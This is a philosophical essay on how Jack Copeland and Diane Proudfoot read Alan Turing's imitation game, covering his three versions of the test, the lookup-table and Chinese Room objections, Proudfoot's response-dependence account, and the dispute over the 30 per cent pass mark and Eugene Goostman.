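# Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot on how to read the Turing test

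## Turing's three versions of the test and the usual reading of them

The Turing test is a proposal by the British mathematician and wartime codebreaker Alan Turing (1912–1954) for addressing the question of whether machines can think. In its best-known form, a person exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a human and a computer posing as a human, and has to say which is which. Turing described this "imitation game" in a philosophy journal in 1950, when only a few electronic computers existed. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued ever since about what a machine's success would show, and about what Turing himself took it to show. The usual answer to the second question is that he was defining thinking as passing the test.

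Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, philosophers long at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, think this answer misreads Turing. Copeland argued this at length in "The Turing Test" (2000), an article in *Minds and Machines*, and again in his introductions to *The Essential Turing* (2004), a collection of Turing's papers. Their fullest joint statement is "Turing's Test", a chapter in *Parsing the Turing Test* (2009). In 2014 Copeland applied the reading to the chatbot Eugene Goostman, whose promoters said it had passed the test. Proudfoot has gone further than the joint work in her own papers, including "A New Interpretation of the Turing Test" and "Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications" (2020), where she asks what Turing thought intelligence was, if he did not define it by the test.

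Copeland and Proudfoot had evidence that most earlier commentators did not use. Turing spoke about thinking machines on BBC radio in 1951 and 1952, but the scripts stayed out of print until Copeland published both in full in 1999. By then the definitional reading was more than forty years old. In the 1951 talk, Turing mentions "something like a viva-voce examination" (an oral exam) as a way of testing a machine, but he gives no new set of rules. The 1952 discussion contains a new version of the test, which differs substantially from both the chess experiment he wrote up in 1948 and the imitation game of 1950, themselves two different versions.

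### The chess experiment of 1948

The first version comes in the closing paragraphs of "Intelligent Machinery", a report Turing wrote for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. No computer then running could have played the machine's part, so he used what he called a paper machine, a program written as instructions for a person to carry out with pencil and paper.

The experiment takes three people. A and C are "rather poor" chess players, and B operates the paper machine. Turing advised that B be both a mathematician and a chess player, so that B could work the machine reasonably fast. C plays a game against either A or the paper machine, with moves passed between two rooms, and Turing thought C might find it "quite difficult to tell" which the opponent was. He added that this was an idealised form of an experiment he had done.

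Copeland and Proudfoot count this as a restricted form of the imitation game. Only chess moves pass between the rooms, and C faces one opponent rather than two at once. Turing gives no pass mark. The choice of weak players matters because a strong player might have recognized the machine within a few moves. Just before describing the experiment, Turing remarks that whether we regard something as intelligent depends partly on our own state of mind and training. Proudfoot later based much of her own account on this remark.

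### The game of 1950

The best-known version of the test is in Turing (1950), *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, published in *Mind*. It starts with a game played by three people, without a machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who may be of either sex and knows them only as X and Y. C asks them questions and must finally say which is the man and which is the woman. The answers should be typewritten, ideally sent by teleprinter, so that C can't use their voices to identify them. The man tries to make C choose wrongly. If C asks about the length of his hair, he may describe a woman's haircut. The woman tries to help C, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. She can say that she is the woman, but this won't help, because the man can say the same.

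Turing then asks what will happen when a machine takes the part of A. The interrogator now has to work out which player is the computer, and can raise almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess problem. Copeland calls the human player the foil, a word he introduced in a 1993 textbook. The foil's job, like the woman's in the first game, is to help the interrogator. The computer can do whatever it takes to force a mistake, including lying. Copeland's short reference article *The Turing Test* (2000) gives two smart moves: answering "No" to "Are you a computer?", and answering a hard multiplication incorrectly after a long pause. Turing's own sample dialogue includes a similar reply. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, the player pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low.

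Turing had the participants communicate by typing because this draws "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". He thought a machine should not lose marks for its looks, any more than a man should for losing a race against an aeroplane.

Turing also proposes judging the result by whether the interrogator is wrong as often with the computer in the game as when a man and a woman are playing. Copeland and Proudfoot take this to mean that the man-imitates-woman game supplies the scoring standard. Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, finds that game only confusing and has called it a "red herring".

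Turing's 1950 paper leaves unclear whether the machine must pretend to be a woman. In one passage the machine takes over from the man, which might mean that it too must pretend to be a woman. Some pages later Turing says that a man takes the part of B. Susan Sterrett (2000) distinguishes two tests. In the first, the computer tries to pass for a woman and we compare its success with a man's at the same task. In the second, it tries to pass for a human being. She thinks the first is the better test, and Saul Traiger (2000) argues that it is the one Turing was advocating. Copeland and Proudfoot doubt that Turing thought he was describing two tests. In the 1951 talk the question is whether a computer can "imitate a brain", with no mention of sex, and in 1952 the machine has to "pretend to be a man". Their reading seems more natural given the later scripts, though the 1950 text alone does not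 settle the matter. Proudfoot says that her account of the test's purpose works on either version.

### The jury of 1952

On 10 January 1952 the BBC recorded *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*, a discussion between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, whose views Turing had attacked in *Mind*. The BBC broadcast it on the Third Programme, its highbrow network, on 14 January and again on 23 January. Proudfoot reports in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that the BBC estimated the audience at about 100,000. Turing declined to define thinking and instead offered "a particular kind of test".

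This version has a jury, whose members "should not be expert about machines". They send questions to the machine in a faraway room, and it sends back typewritten answers. The jurors can ask anything, and their questions need not really be questions. Turing compared this to a law court, and would have let a juror accuse the player of only pretending to be human. The machine may use tricks to seem more human, such as hesitating before it answers or making spelling mistakes. To pass, it must convince "a considerable proportion" of the jury that it is human. Turing suggested calling machines that pass "Grade A" machines, to avoid prejudging whether they think.

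The main change from 1950 to 1952 is that the jury questions one hidden player at a time. The 1950 interrogator knows that exactly one of the two players is a computer and can compare their answers. Jurors have no second player for comparison and don't know how many machines and how many men they will meet. Turing saw that a cautious jury could then say "machine" every time without ever looking foolish, so he had each jury judge "quite a number of times", with a real man sometimes at the other end. Chatbot contests later supplied some evidence on whether this is enough in practice to stop judges from always saying "machine". Turing says nothing in 1952 about scoring the machine against a man who imitates a woman.

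### Thinking as passing the test

The usual reading rests on a few technical terms, and its holders do not always use them in the same way.

An operational definition fixes what a word means by naming a procedure and its result. If a hospital defines "fever" as a reading above 38 degrees on its thermometer, a patient whose reading is 39 has a fever by definition, even if the thermometer is broken. The American philosopher Ned Block (1981) points out in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that defining intelligence operationally by the Turing test likewise makes the test an instrument that cannot err. It then becomes absurd to ask whether a machine that passed is really intelligent, or whether one that failed was just unlucky.

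Behaviourism is the view that having a mind consists in behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways. For a behaviourist, being afraid of dogs means being disposed to back away, sweat or cross the road if a dog comes near. This allows for a person who is afraid of dogs but has never met one. Block explains in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* that something can likewise be intelligent without ever having had the chance to show it. A behaviourist version of the Turing-test definition therefore identifies intelligence with the disposition to pass the test if somebody gives it, which avoids the broken-thermometer problem.

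The last two terms are "sufficient" and "necessary". A condition is sufficient for a property if anything that meets the condition must have the property, and necessary if nothing can have the property without meeting the condition. Copeland's example is that breathing spontaneously is sufficient but not necessary for being alive, since a patient on a ventilator is also alive. An ordinary definition gives conditions that are together necessary and sufficient, which philosophers express as "if and only if". For example, someone is a bachelor if and only if he is an unmarried man of marriageable age.

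On what Proudfoot calls the orthodox interpretation, Turing gave an operational or behaviorist definition of thinking or intelligence. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, read him this way in their 1956 preface to the collection *Automata Studies*. They credited him with an "interesting definition" on which a machine counts as capable of thinking if it can answer questions well enough to deceive a human questioner for a reasonable time. They thought the definition had the advantage of being "operational, or, in the psychologists' term, behavioristic". Block, in a 1990 textbook chapter, called it an "especially influential behaviorist definition of intelligence" and stated it as a biconditional: "The computer is intelligent if and only if the judge cannot tell the difference". Hodges wrote in his biography that Turing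 had introduced "an operational definition" of thinking or intelligence "by means of a sexual guessing game". The psychologist Robert French opened his 2000 survey of the test's first fifty years by calling it "a simple operational definition of intelligence". Proudfoot also quotes an earlier formula of French's, "what acts sufficiently intelligent is intelligent", which strictly gives only a sufficient condition.

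The 1950 paper gives considerable support to the careful writers who read Turing's test as a definition of thinking. Turing opens with the question "Can machines think?" and says that one ought to begin by defining "machine" and "think". He refuses to take the definitions from ordinary usage, because that would turn the question into one for a Gallup poll. "Instead of attempting such a definition", he writes, he will replace the question with another that is "closely related to it" and in "relatively unambiguous words". "Such a definition" can be read as covering only definitions drawn from common usage, and on that reading Turing goes on to supply a new definition of his own. He then refers to the game as "our criterion for 'thinking'". Later he calls the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and asks instead whether there are imaginable digital computers that would do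 well in the game. If somebody replaces a meaningless question with a clear one, it is fair to suppose that the clear one carries whatever meaning the old one was supposed to have.

Block offers what may be the best argument for this reading, based on Turing's earlier work. In 1936 Turing replaced the vague idea of a calculation that one can do mechanically with a precise concept, computability by what we now call a Turing machine. The precise concept did everything that anyone wanted from the vague one, and Block thinks Turing was hoping to do the same with intelligence. He also explains why the game would have seemed suited to this. A behaviourist has to describe intelligent behaviour without using mental words, so "gives sensible answers" will not do, because "sensible" is already a mental notion. Turing could avoid this problem by defining intelligence by whether a human judge can tell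 computer and person apart.

Hodges reaches much the same conclusion with an argument from fairness. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, he writes that Turing wanted to avoid disputes about what thinking and consciousness are, and offer a criterion that relies on "external observation alone". We judge that other people think by watching and listening to them, since we cannot look inside them, and Turing held that machines deserve the same treatment. Hodges concludes that if the computer wins the game, "it must be credited with intelligence".

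Block sees that one passage fits the usual reading badly. Turing concedes that a machine might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" but is very different from what a human does, so the machine would fail the game. Block takes this as a retreat. He thinks Turing first treated passing the game as both necessary and sufficient for intelligence, then under pressure dropped the claim that it is necessary, while still holding that whatever passes is intelligent.

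Even that half can be challenged if it is meant to hold by definition. Shannon and McCarthy had already imagined a machine with a stored reply to everything an interrogator could type. Block worked the idea out in detail and said his machine had "the intelligence of a jukebox". He agrees that nobody could build it, since there are too many possible conversations to store. But a definition has to hold in every case we can coherently describe, as the definition of "bachelor" does, so on the usual reading Block's imaginary machine is enough to refute Turing.

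## Why Copeland and Proudfoot deny that Turing defined thinking

Copeland and Proudfoot, in their chapter for Epstein, Roberts and Beber's collection *Parsing the Turing Test* (2009), take Turing's remarks in the 1952 broadcast as an explicit denial that the test defines thinking. Turing said, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking". If he had to, he added, he could probably say only that it was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head". He did not see why anyone needed to agree on a definition. After describing the jury test, he said that asking whether machines could pass it was "not the same" as asking whether they think, though "near enough for our present purpose".

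They also rely on Turing's concession in 1950 that a thinking machine might fail the test. In his introduction to Turing's paper, Copeland argues that if something can think and still fail, then thinking is not the same as passing, and passing is at most sufficient for thinking. Block calls this a retreat from a stronger claim, but Copeland and Proudfoot say that Turing never made that claim. Turing grants the point on the third page of a 28-page article, soon after introducing the game.

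Copeland and Proudfoot add that Turing replaced only the general question "Can machines think?", asking instead whether any imaginable digital computer would do well in the game. He never proposes to replace "Can this machine think?" with "Does this machine do well?" A machine's failure therefore doesn't show that it can't think, and the general question would still be open even if every machine failed. Turing also calls the replacement tentative, and says we can't altogether abandon the original question because "opinions will differ as to the appropriateness of the substitution". These remarks are weaker evidence, since someone proposing a new technical definition might also invite objections.

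A broadcast from 1952 can't settle what Turing meant in 1950. He may have changed his mind, or simply not wanted to argue about definitions on the radio. He could also have declined to define the ordinary word while offering a precise substitute for it, which is roughly what Block thinks he did. But Block's comparison with 1936 fails in an important respect, because Turing meant his 1936 concept to cover every mechanical calculation, whereas he admits that the game would miss some thinking machines. Even as a technical substitute for "thinking", success in the game would be a sufficient condition but not a necessary one. Copeland goes too far when he says that there is "no textual evidence" for the definitional reading, because the opening of the 1950 paper can be read that way. But Turing's admission on the third page is very hard to reconcile with any "if and only if" definition, even without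 the broadcast.

### Is a sufficient condition still behaviourism?

Block could accept most of this, since he already thought that Turing ended up with only a sufficient condition. So could the American philosopher John Searle, who has a chapter in the same 2009 collection and leaves Turing's intentions aside. Searle distinguishes several ways to interpret a pass. His Strong Turing Test is the behaviourist one. On his Modified Strong Turing Test, thought processes are something inside the machine, beyond its behaviour, but passing is still conclusive proof of them. Searle rejects both, because different mechanisms can produce the same outward result. An electric engine can match the power of a petrol engine, but this doesn't prove that it uses internal combustion.

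Dropping "and only if" does not answer Searle. The strength of the remaining "if" matters more. If Turing thought it part of the meaning of "thinking" that whatever passes the test thinks, his view was behaviourist enough for Block's purposes, and a single coherent counterexample would refute it. But if he thought only that any machine that passes will in fact think, he made no claim about what thinking consists in. Copeland and Proudfoot attribute only this weaker claim to him, and their answer to the lookup-table machine depends on it.

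### The lookup table and the actual world

Philosophers say that a definition must be true in every possible world, that is, every way things could have been. Copeland and Proudfoot accept that, if lookup-table machines don't think, there is a possible world where "if M does well in the imitation game, then M thinks" is false. In that world, such a machine finds its stored replies within seconds and so does well without thinking. But they see no evidence that Turing claimed the sentence was true beyond the actual world, and he didn't need that to recommend the game as a practical test. A doctor can likewise rely on a blood test that only one real disease turns positive, even though we can imagine another disease that would do the same.

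The table would have to be absurdly large. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) suggests limiting the judge to 500 characters at a time, with a reply ready for anything the judge might type. If the judge used only the 26 letters and the space bar, there would be more than 10^715 possible 500-character messages for the first turn alone. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

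Turing knew that such tables were possible in principle. He wrote in 1950 that a finite table can describe any machine that jumps between a finite number of states, and that a computer supplied with the table could mimic the machine, given enough storage and speed. In the 1952 discussion, Newman said that it would take only an hour or two to write a routine that made the Manchester computer analyse every possible variation of chess and find the best move, if you didn't mind waiting "thousands of millions of years" for it to run. Turing answered that "this time factor" would involve "all the real technical difficulty".

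Copeland and Proudfoot use this exchange to construct a reply to the lookup-table objection. They argue that nobody could build the machine, because of the storage it would need, and that if somebody did, it would take far too long to answer to count as imitating a brain. The point about storage is stronger than the point about time, because Newman was describing a machine that works through chess positions, not one that retrieves stored replies.

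A program can retrieve a stored reply quickly if its programmers arrange the replies as a branching tree, as McDermott does, and the program follows one branch for each message. Block agreed that nobody could build the machine, and Proudfoot quotes him as conceding in 1995 that no machine could access the stored strings "in anything like real time".

McDermott agrees that Turing did not define thinking, but doesn't see "what difference the possible worlds make". He would rather deny that Block's table is obviously unintelligent. Suppose that researchers one day write a program that models a human mind. They could then convert it automatically into an equivalent table, much as programmers optimise other software, and McDermott thinks that we should credit the table with whatever mental states we credited to the original. Unlike Copeland and Proudfoot's reply, his argument assumes that such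 a model is possible. The possible worlds do make a difference, because Block's machine can refute a definition but not a claim about the actual world. But they give us no reason to believe that claim, since somebody might still build a different unthinking machine that passes the test.

Searle's Chinese Room is supposed to describe a machine of this kind. A clerk who knows no Chinese follows English rule books for manipulating Chinese symbols, and the room's replies pass the test in Chinese. Copeland's "logical reply" is that the room as a whole passes, not the clerk, and that the room may understand Chinese even if the clerk doesn't. Similarly, if a clerk hasn't filed for bankruptcy, it doesn't follow that the company he works for hasn't. Copeland claims only that Searle's conclusion doesn't follow, not that the room understands Chinese.

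### Turing's principle

Copeland and Proudfoot still have to explain why passing the test should be a sign of thinking. They appeal to what Copeland in 2000 named Turing's principle: a machine that imitates the intellectual behaviour of a human brain can properly be said to think. They find this principle in Turing's 1951 radio talk, where he argues that a computer can imitate any machine whose behaviour we can in principle calculate. If the brain is such a machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain, and Turing says it "will also be a brain". He admits that one could reasonably challenge the assumption that the brain's behaviour is calculable.

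The imitation game then tests how good the imitation is, because the interrogator can ask about almost any field of human endeavour. Success over many games indicates that the machine imitates the brain's intellectual behaviour, and by Turing's principle, such a machine thinks.

This explains why Turing replaced one question with the other, but Block and Searle would reject the principle. Copeland and Proudfoot acknowledge that Turing never explicitly justified it. He wrote in 1950 that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views, and elsewhere he asked only for "fair play" for machines. They find "what looks like a rationale" in his 1948 report, where he calls intelligence an "emotional concept", but they do not develop this remark into a theory.

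### Moor's inductive reading

The philosopher James Moor had already rejected the definitional reading in 1976. He valued the game as a source of inductive evidence. In his view, we believe that other people think because this is part of a theory that explains their actions by how they process information internally. Moor sees no reason why we couldn't use the same kind of reasoning to learn that a computer thinks. We could change our minds given new evidence, such as a poor performance in a later game or the discovery of a lookup table inside the machine.

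Proudfoot doubts that this was Turing's view. She points out that any reading on which passing doesn't logically guarantee intelligence can deal with the lookup table, so Moor's has no special advantage there. She also objects that Moor tells us nothing about intelligence except that success in the game indicates it, while Turing discussed what intelligence is. In a later paper, Proudfoot cites Newman's 1952 comment that Turing's test does not let you "go behind the scenes and criticise the method". She says that Turing agreed, but Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, says only that Turing didn't object.

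Newman's comment is weak evidence against Moor. An examiner who marks only the written answers can still learn something about what goes on in a student's head. Even if Moor is wrong about Turing's philosophy of mind, he could still be right about what the test is good for.

### Intelligence as an "emotional concept"

Proudfoot's own account starts from the last section of Turing's 1948 report, "Intelligence as an emotional concept". Turing says there that how intelligent we judge a thing to be depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing's properties. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence". One person may therefore consider a machine intelligent while another, who has found out its rules, does not. Turing then describes the chess experiment as one "on these lines". Proudfoot credits Copeland with pointing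 out to her how close together the remark and the experiment are, but she developed the theory based on them herself.

Proudfoot takes "emotional concept" to be Turing's name for what philosophers now call a response-dependent concept. On a response-dependence theory of colour, for example, a thing is red if and only if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions. Proudfoot adapts this to Turing by dropping "and only if", because he offers only a sufficient condition. She replaces normal conditions with an imitation game with no limits on topic, and normal observers with an average interrogator, who is no expert on machines. She also restricts the claim to the actual world, to exclude lookup tables. On her reading in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (Proudfoot 2022), a computer x is intelligent (or thinks) if, in the actual world and in an unrestricted computer-imitates-human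 game, x appears intelligent to an average interrogator.

Proudfoot argues that this explains the game's design. A behaviourist could just give the machine a set of tasks, but Turing hides the players, has the machine deceive, and checks whether the interrogator judges wrongly. But Block also has an explanation for the interrogator, which is that a human judge saves the behaviourist from having to describe intelligent behaviour in mental terms. Proudfoot's comparison with free will is more distinctive. When critics said that machines can't originate anything, Turing asked whether a learning machine could surprise its teacher. He said in 1951 that if the machine did something interesting that we hadn't anticipated, he would be inclined to say that the machine had originated it. Here too he replaces a question about the machine with one about somebody's reaction to it.

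Proudfoot's account differs from the one in the joint chapter. By Turing's principle, a machine thinks because of what it does. Proudfoot says that neither behaviour nor computation inside the machine is enough, because the observer's response is part of what makes something intelligent. The two accounts might never disagree about an actual machine, since the 2009 chapter counts long-run success with ordinary judges as faithful imitation. But they disagree about why the machine counts as thinking. The 1951 talk fits the principle better, because Turing says there that a computer programmed to imitate a brain will also be a brain, without mentioning an observer.

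### Objections to Proudfoot's reading

The philosopher Peter Millican thinks that Turing called intelligence "emotional" as a warning against prejudice. He also suggests that Turing was sometimes careless, and cites Turing's friend, the logician Robin Gandy. Gandy described the 1950 paper as "propaganda" and remembered Turing reading parts of it aloud with a smile. Proudfoot replies that Turing wrote the 1948 report for the laboratory's executive committee, so it is unlikely to be propaganda. She adds that if imagining intelligence in a machine were a mistake, it would be odd to design a game in which the machine succeeds by getting the interrogator to make that mistake.

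Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, had already separated Turing's uses of "emotional". Besides applying the word to the idea of intelligence, he called some objections to machine intelligence "purely emotional", meaning irrational, and he joked about "emotional" communication when he trained a simple machine with "pleasure" and "pain" signals. But Turing connects the first two uses. Wheeler quotes him as saying that we can't wholly ignore the irrational objections, because the idea of intelligence is itself emotional. This gives Millican more support than Proudfoot allows. Her theory also differs from Turing's words, since he writes about when we *regard* something as intelligent and her criterion is about when it *is* intelligent. Wheeler, who is sympathetic, reconciles the two by reading "regard" as "rightly regard".

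Bernardo Gonçalves, in a 2020 doctoral thesis, objects that a subjective, "mathematically empty" notion wouldn't help anyone build an intelligent machine. He says it would encourage engineers to build machines that deceive, and that "mechanical parrots" would pass. Proudfoot answers that a judgement can depend on human responses without depending on anyone's personal bias. The interrogator can't see the machine and questions a human alongside it, so any tendency to see human qualities in the players should affect both equally. Researchers also need a way to know when they have succeeded, and they can make the test gradually harder by replacing a child foil with an adult. She sees no reason to think that a machine built simply to deceive would do better than others, and whether it would is an empirical question that philosophy can't settle.

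For Shlomo Danziger, a machine is intelligent if society perceives it as potentially intelligent, and success in the game would merely cause society to see machines that way. Proudfoot replies that Turing thought it absurd to settle the question by opinion poll. Turing also expected people to say of each new achievement that they "wouldn't call it thinking", so he can hardly have expected the game to persuade them.

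Wheeler accepts that Turing had a response-dependence view but thinks that Proudfoot has chosen the wrong kind. On the kind he attributes to her, being intelligent is just appearing intelligent to the right observer in the right conditions. He prefers to compare intelligence with water. We first pick out water by how it looks, feels and tastes, but it is water because of its chemical structure, H2O. In the same way, the interrogator would provisionally judge a machine to be intelligent, and some underlying pattern of computation would determine whether it really was.

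Wheeler thinks his version handles experts better. Some AI experts may understand a machine too well to call it intelligent. On Proudfoot's account, they are wrong only because experts don't count as average interrogators, while on Wheeler's, they are wrong about what is going on inside the machine. Wheeler also worries that it may be circular to explain intelligence by judgements that take intelligence to make. His version also lets us withdraw the verdict that a machine is intelligent if we open it and find the wrong sort of mechanism.

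Proudfoot had called it anachronistic to ask whether Turing meant the concept of intelligence or the property, because his remarks suggest both. In 2022 she said she would answer Wheeler in a forthcoming paper. Wheeler's view may be the better theory of intelligence, but it is harder to find in Turing, who never says that a hidden pattern of computation settles whether something is intelligent. He said in 1952 that once we see cause and effect working themselves out in the brain, we regard the process as "unimaginative donkey-work" and no longer as thinking.

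## The fifty-year prediction and what counts as passing

Turing's principle and Proudfoot's criterion both apply only to a machine that succeeds in the imitation game, so we need to know how much success is enough. Many people take the answer from a forecast in Turing's 1950 paper. He believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers to play the game well. After five minutes of questions, he wrote, "an average interrogator will not have more than 70 per cent chance" of correctly telling the players apart. He assumed a storage capacity of about a billion bits (125 megabytes), roughly 6,000 times what the Manchester computer had.

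The interrogator has to say which player is which, so if at most 70 per cent of identifications are right, at least 30 per cent are wrong. Someone who tossed a coin would be wrong half the time, so Turing's forecast allowed interrogators in 2000 to do a good deal better than guessing.

In their chapter for Epstein and colleagues, Copeland and Proudfoot correct Blay Whitby's 1996 claim that Turing expected computers to deceive the interrogator 70 per cent of the time. That would have been a strange prediction, since interrogators who are wrong that often could do better by reversing all their verdicts.

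A more serious mistake is to treat the forecast as the pass mark, so that a machine passes once it fools 30 per cent of interrogators for five minutes. Turing gives the forecast in the sixth section of his paper, among "my own beliefs in the matter", long after he has described the game. He immediately goes on to predict that by the end of the century one would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, and nobody treats that prediction as a rule of the test.

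Turing's wording gives the pass-mark reading some support. He replaces "Can machines think?" with the question whether imaginable computers would "do well" in the game, and he predicts that computers will play it "so well that" interrogators are wrong 30 per cent of the time. The second phrase could be taken to explain the first. But it could also simply predict a level of performance, as when a coach predicts that a runner will soon be good enough to run a mile in five minutes, without saying that five minutes will win the race.

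### The man-imitates-woman game as the standard

Copeland and Proudfoot find the real pass mark in the opening section of Turing's paper, where he asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" when a computer takes the man's place as when a man and a woman are playing. On their reading, the computer passes if it fools interrogators at least as often as a man does when he imitates a woman.

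If Copeland and Proudfoot are right, we need the all-human game to score the test, so it is not the "red herring" that Hodges took it for.

If men fool the judges in 40 games out of 100, a machine that fools them in 30 has fulfilled the fifty-year forecast but failed the test. If men fool them in only 20, the same machine passes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also lists accounts on which the machine must do better than chance at convincing the interrogator that it is the human, which sets a fixed mark of 50 per cent. By that rule, a machine that fools the judges in 30 or even 45 games fails however the men do, although 45 beats the men's score in both examples.

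There is a good case for comparing the machine with a man who pretends to be a woman, rather than setting a fixed mark. The man can think, and he has to deceive the judges, as the machine does, while the other player can tell the truth. If judges catch him 60 times in 100, it seems unfair to demand more of the machine. The comparison also makes some allowance for easy judges and short games, since these help the man too. But in the example the machine plays equally well both times, and whether it passes depends on how good men are at imitating women. If men were very bad at this, a poor machine could pass, and it is hard to see what that would show about thinking.

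Turing does not return to the comparison with men imitating women, even when he later imagines trying the game with existing computers, using a number of interrogators and compiling statistics on "how often the right identification was given". But the opening question is the closest he comes in 1950 to saying what result would count as success, and Copeland and Proudfoot are right to give it more weight than a forecast.

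Sterrett (2000), in *Turing's Two Tests For Intelligence*, also compares the machine with the man, but in her preferred test both try to pass for a woman, so their scores measure the same thing. Copeland and Proudfoot read Turing as comparing a man's score at one task with a machine's score at another. Sterrett argues that her two tests are not equivalent and can give different results. For instance, a machine might easily pass for a human being but be worse than most men at passing for a woman. She thinks her preferred test is a better indication of intelligence because it requires resourcefulness and a critical attitude to one's own habits. The test uses a human performance to set the standard, but the machine doesn't have to resemble that performance.

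Sterrett's version is probably the better experiment, but it is a poor reading of Turing's later scripts. Bishop (2010) finds that the core of the 1950 paper also strongly supports the standard version.

### Samples of an open-ended game

The difference between 40 games and 30 in the example could be luck. Even if the man and the machine were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in six. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber raised a broader worry in 1994. He read Turing as holding that anything people can mistake for a human in conversation must be intelligent. On that reading, a machine might qualify only because its judges were gullible or because it happened to perform unusually well.

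Copeland and Proudfoot answer that Turing need not have thought that one test settles the matter. They compare him with Géraud de Cordemoy, a follower of Descartes, who argued in 1668 that echoes and parrots don't think, because they only repeat what they hear. De Cordemoy would credit another body with a soul only if it used speech as he himself did in every experiment he could make. Similarly, a machine that passes one or several Turing tests may turn out to play rather poorly in later ones.

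They describe two games with no time limit. In one a man imitates a woman, in the other a machine imitates a human, and the judges are the mix of people one might meet on the London Underground. The machine faithfully imitates the brain if, in the long run, judges identify it correctly no more often than they identify the man. This has to hold whatever the judges ask and however long they play, up to the length of a human life. Any practical test is only a sample of this game. If the machine does well in several samples, we may be persuaded that it would continue to do so, but this assumes the samples are representative, and further rounds could change our minds.

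This answers the worry about luck well, because a lucky machine will be found out if people keep playing. It also explains why the test is complete even though Turing didn't specify the number of judges or the length of the game. It answers the worry about gullibility less well. If most passengers on the Underground are too ready to imagine a person behind the text, more games with passengers will only repeat the error. Scoring the machine against the man helps if the judges are just as easy to fool about a player's sex, but they may not be.

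The open-ended game is also Copeland and Proudfoot's construction, which they say only is "entirely consistent" with Turing's account. In 1952 Turing did want each jury to judge many times, but only to stop jurors from always saying "machine".

### "At least 100 years"

Turing made a second forecast in the 1952 broadcast. Newman said he would like to watch the contest, but that it would be a long time before a machine could "stand any chance" "with no questions barred". Turing agreed and thought it would take "at least 100 years".

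Copeland and Proudfoot think this forecast has a harder target than the one from 1950, which was only about fooling interrogators 30 per cent of the time in five minutes. They take Turing to be predicting that no computer will pass before 2052, where passing means matching the men's score, as in the 1950 scoring rule, with no questions barred. If they are right, this is further evidence that 30 per cent was never the pass mark, since Turing would hardly have expected machines to reach the pass mark by 2000 and also not to pass for another half-century.

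The details of the exchange don't fit this reading very well. Interrogators in the 1950 game could already ask about almost anything, so "no questions barred" adds little. Newman asked when a machine would "stand any chance", which sounds like less than passing. Copeland and Proudfoot themselves argue that the 1950 game is harder for the machine than the 1952 version, because an interrogator with two players to compare can notice small flaws that a juror might overlook. Turing would then have allowed twice as long for the easier format. Copeland and Proudfoot also have to bring in the scoring rule from 1950, because Turing doesn't mention it in the broadcast.

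The best evidence that the two forecasts had different targets is the five-minute limit, which appears only in the first. A machine might fool an interrogator in a short chat decades before it could do so in a long interrogation. But Turing may have become more pessimistic, or just have given a quick answer to a friend on the radio. If he had changed his mind, the broadcast would be weak evidence of what he counted as a pass in 1950. The case against the 30 per cent mark would then have to rest on the 1950 paper alone, which supports it well enough.

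### The Eugene Goostman dispute

In June 2014, the organisers of a contest at the Royal Society in London announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had become the first program to pass the Turing test. The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) defines passing as fooling judges more than 30 per cent of the time in a series of five-minute conversations. Eugene convinced 10 of the 30 judges (33 per cent), the minimum needed to pass.

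Each judge chatted with a human and a machine during the same five minutes, which left an average of two and a half minutes with each. Eugene posed as a 13-year-old boy, and its creator, Vladimir Veselov, said this age made it "perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything".

Copeland replied in HuffPost's *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test* that the organisers, Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah, had mistaken Turing's prediction about the year 2000 for a standard for passing. He added that Turing had also said no program would pass before 2050 at the earliest, so "obviously" Turing did not regard fooling 30 per cent of judges for five minutes as a pass. This is obvious only if the two forecasts had different targets. Turing's 1950 scoring rule, which compares the machine's success with that of a man imitating a woman, would have given Copeland a better argument, but he omits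 the comparison and says only that judges must be mistaken "often enough".

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad also rejected the pass mark. In *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll* (2014), he calls the forecast a "throwaway remark" and says that a machine must be indistinguishable from a real pen-pal, for a lifetime if need be. This standard resembles Copeland and Proudfoot's open-ended game, but Harnad adds that the test was never about fooling anyone. That claim is hard to reconcile with Turing's game, in which the machine is supposed to make the interrogator choose wrongly.

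Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity*, concede that Turing's sentence reads more like a prediction. They defend the 30 per cent mark because this is the only place where he directly stated parameters for the game. In their view, he did not present the game as an indication of intelligence, and a pass shows only that a machine can carry on a short conversation. But Turing called the game "our criterion for 'thinking'", and his comparison with the man-imitates-woman game also sets a standard, though not a numerical one.

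The 1952 broadcast supports Warwick and Shah more than the forecast does. In it, Turing requires only that the machine fool "a considerable proportion" of the jury, and one juror in three is arguably a considerable proportion. Copeland's article quotes Turing's remarks about tricks and inexpert judges from the broadcast, but not this one. But Turing thought success with such a jury was at least a century away. If fooling a third of the jurors after five minutes would have satisfied him, he must have given up his earlier fifty-year forecast.

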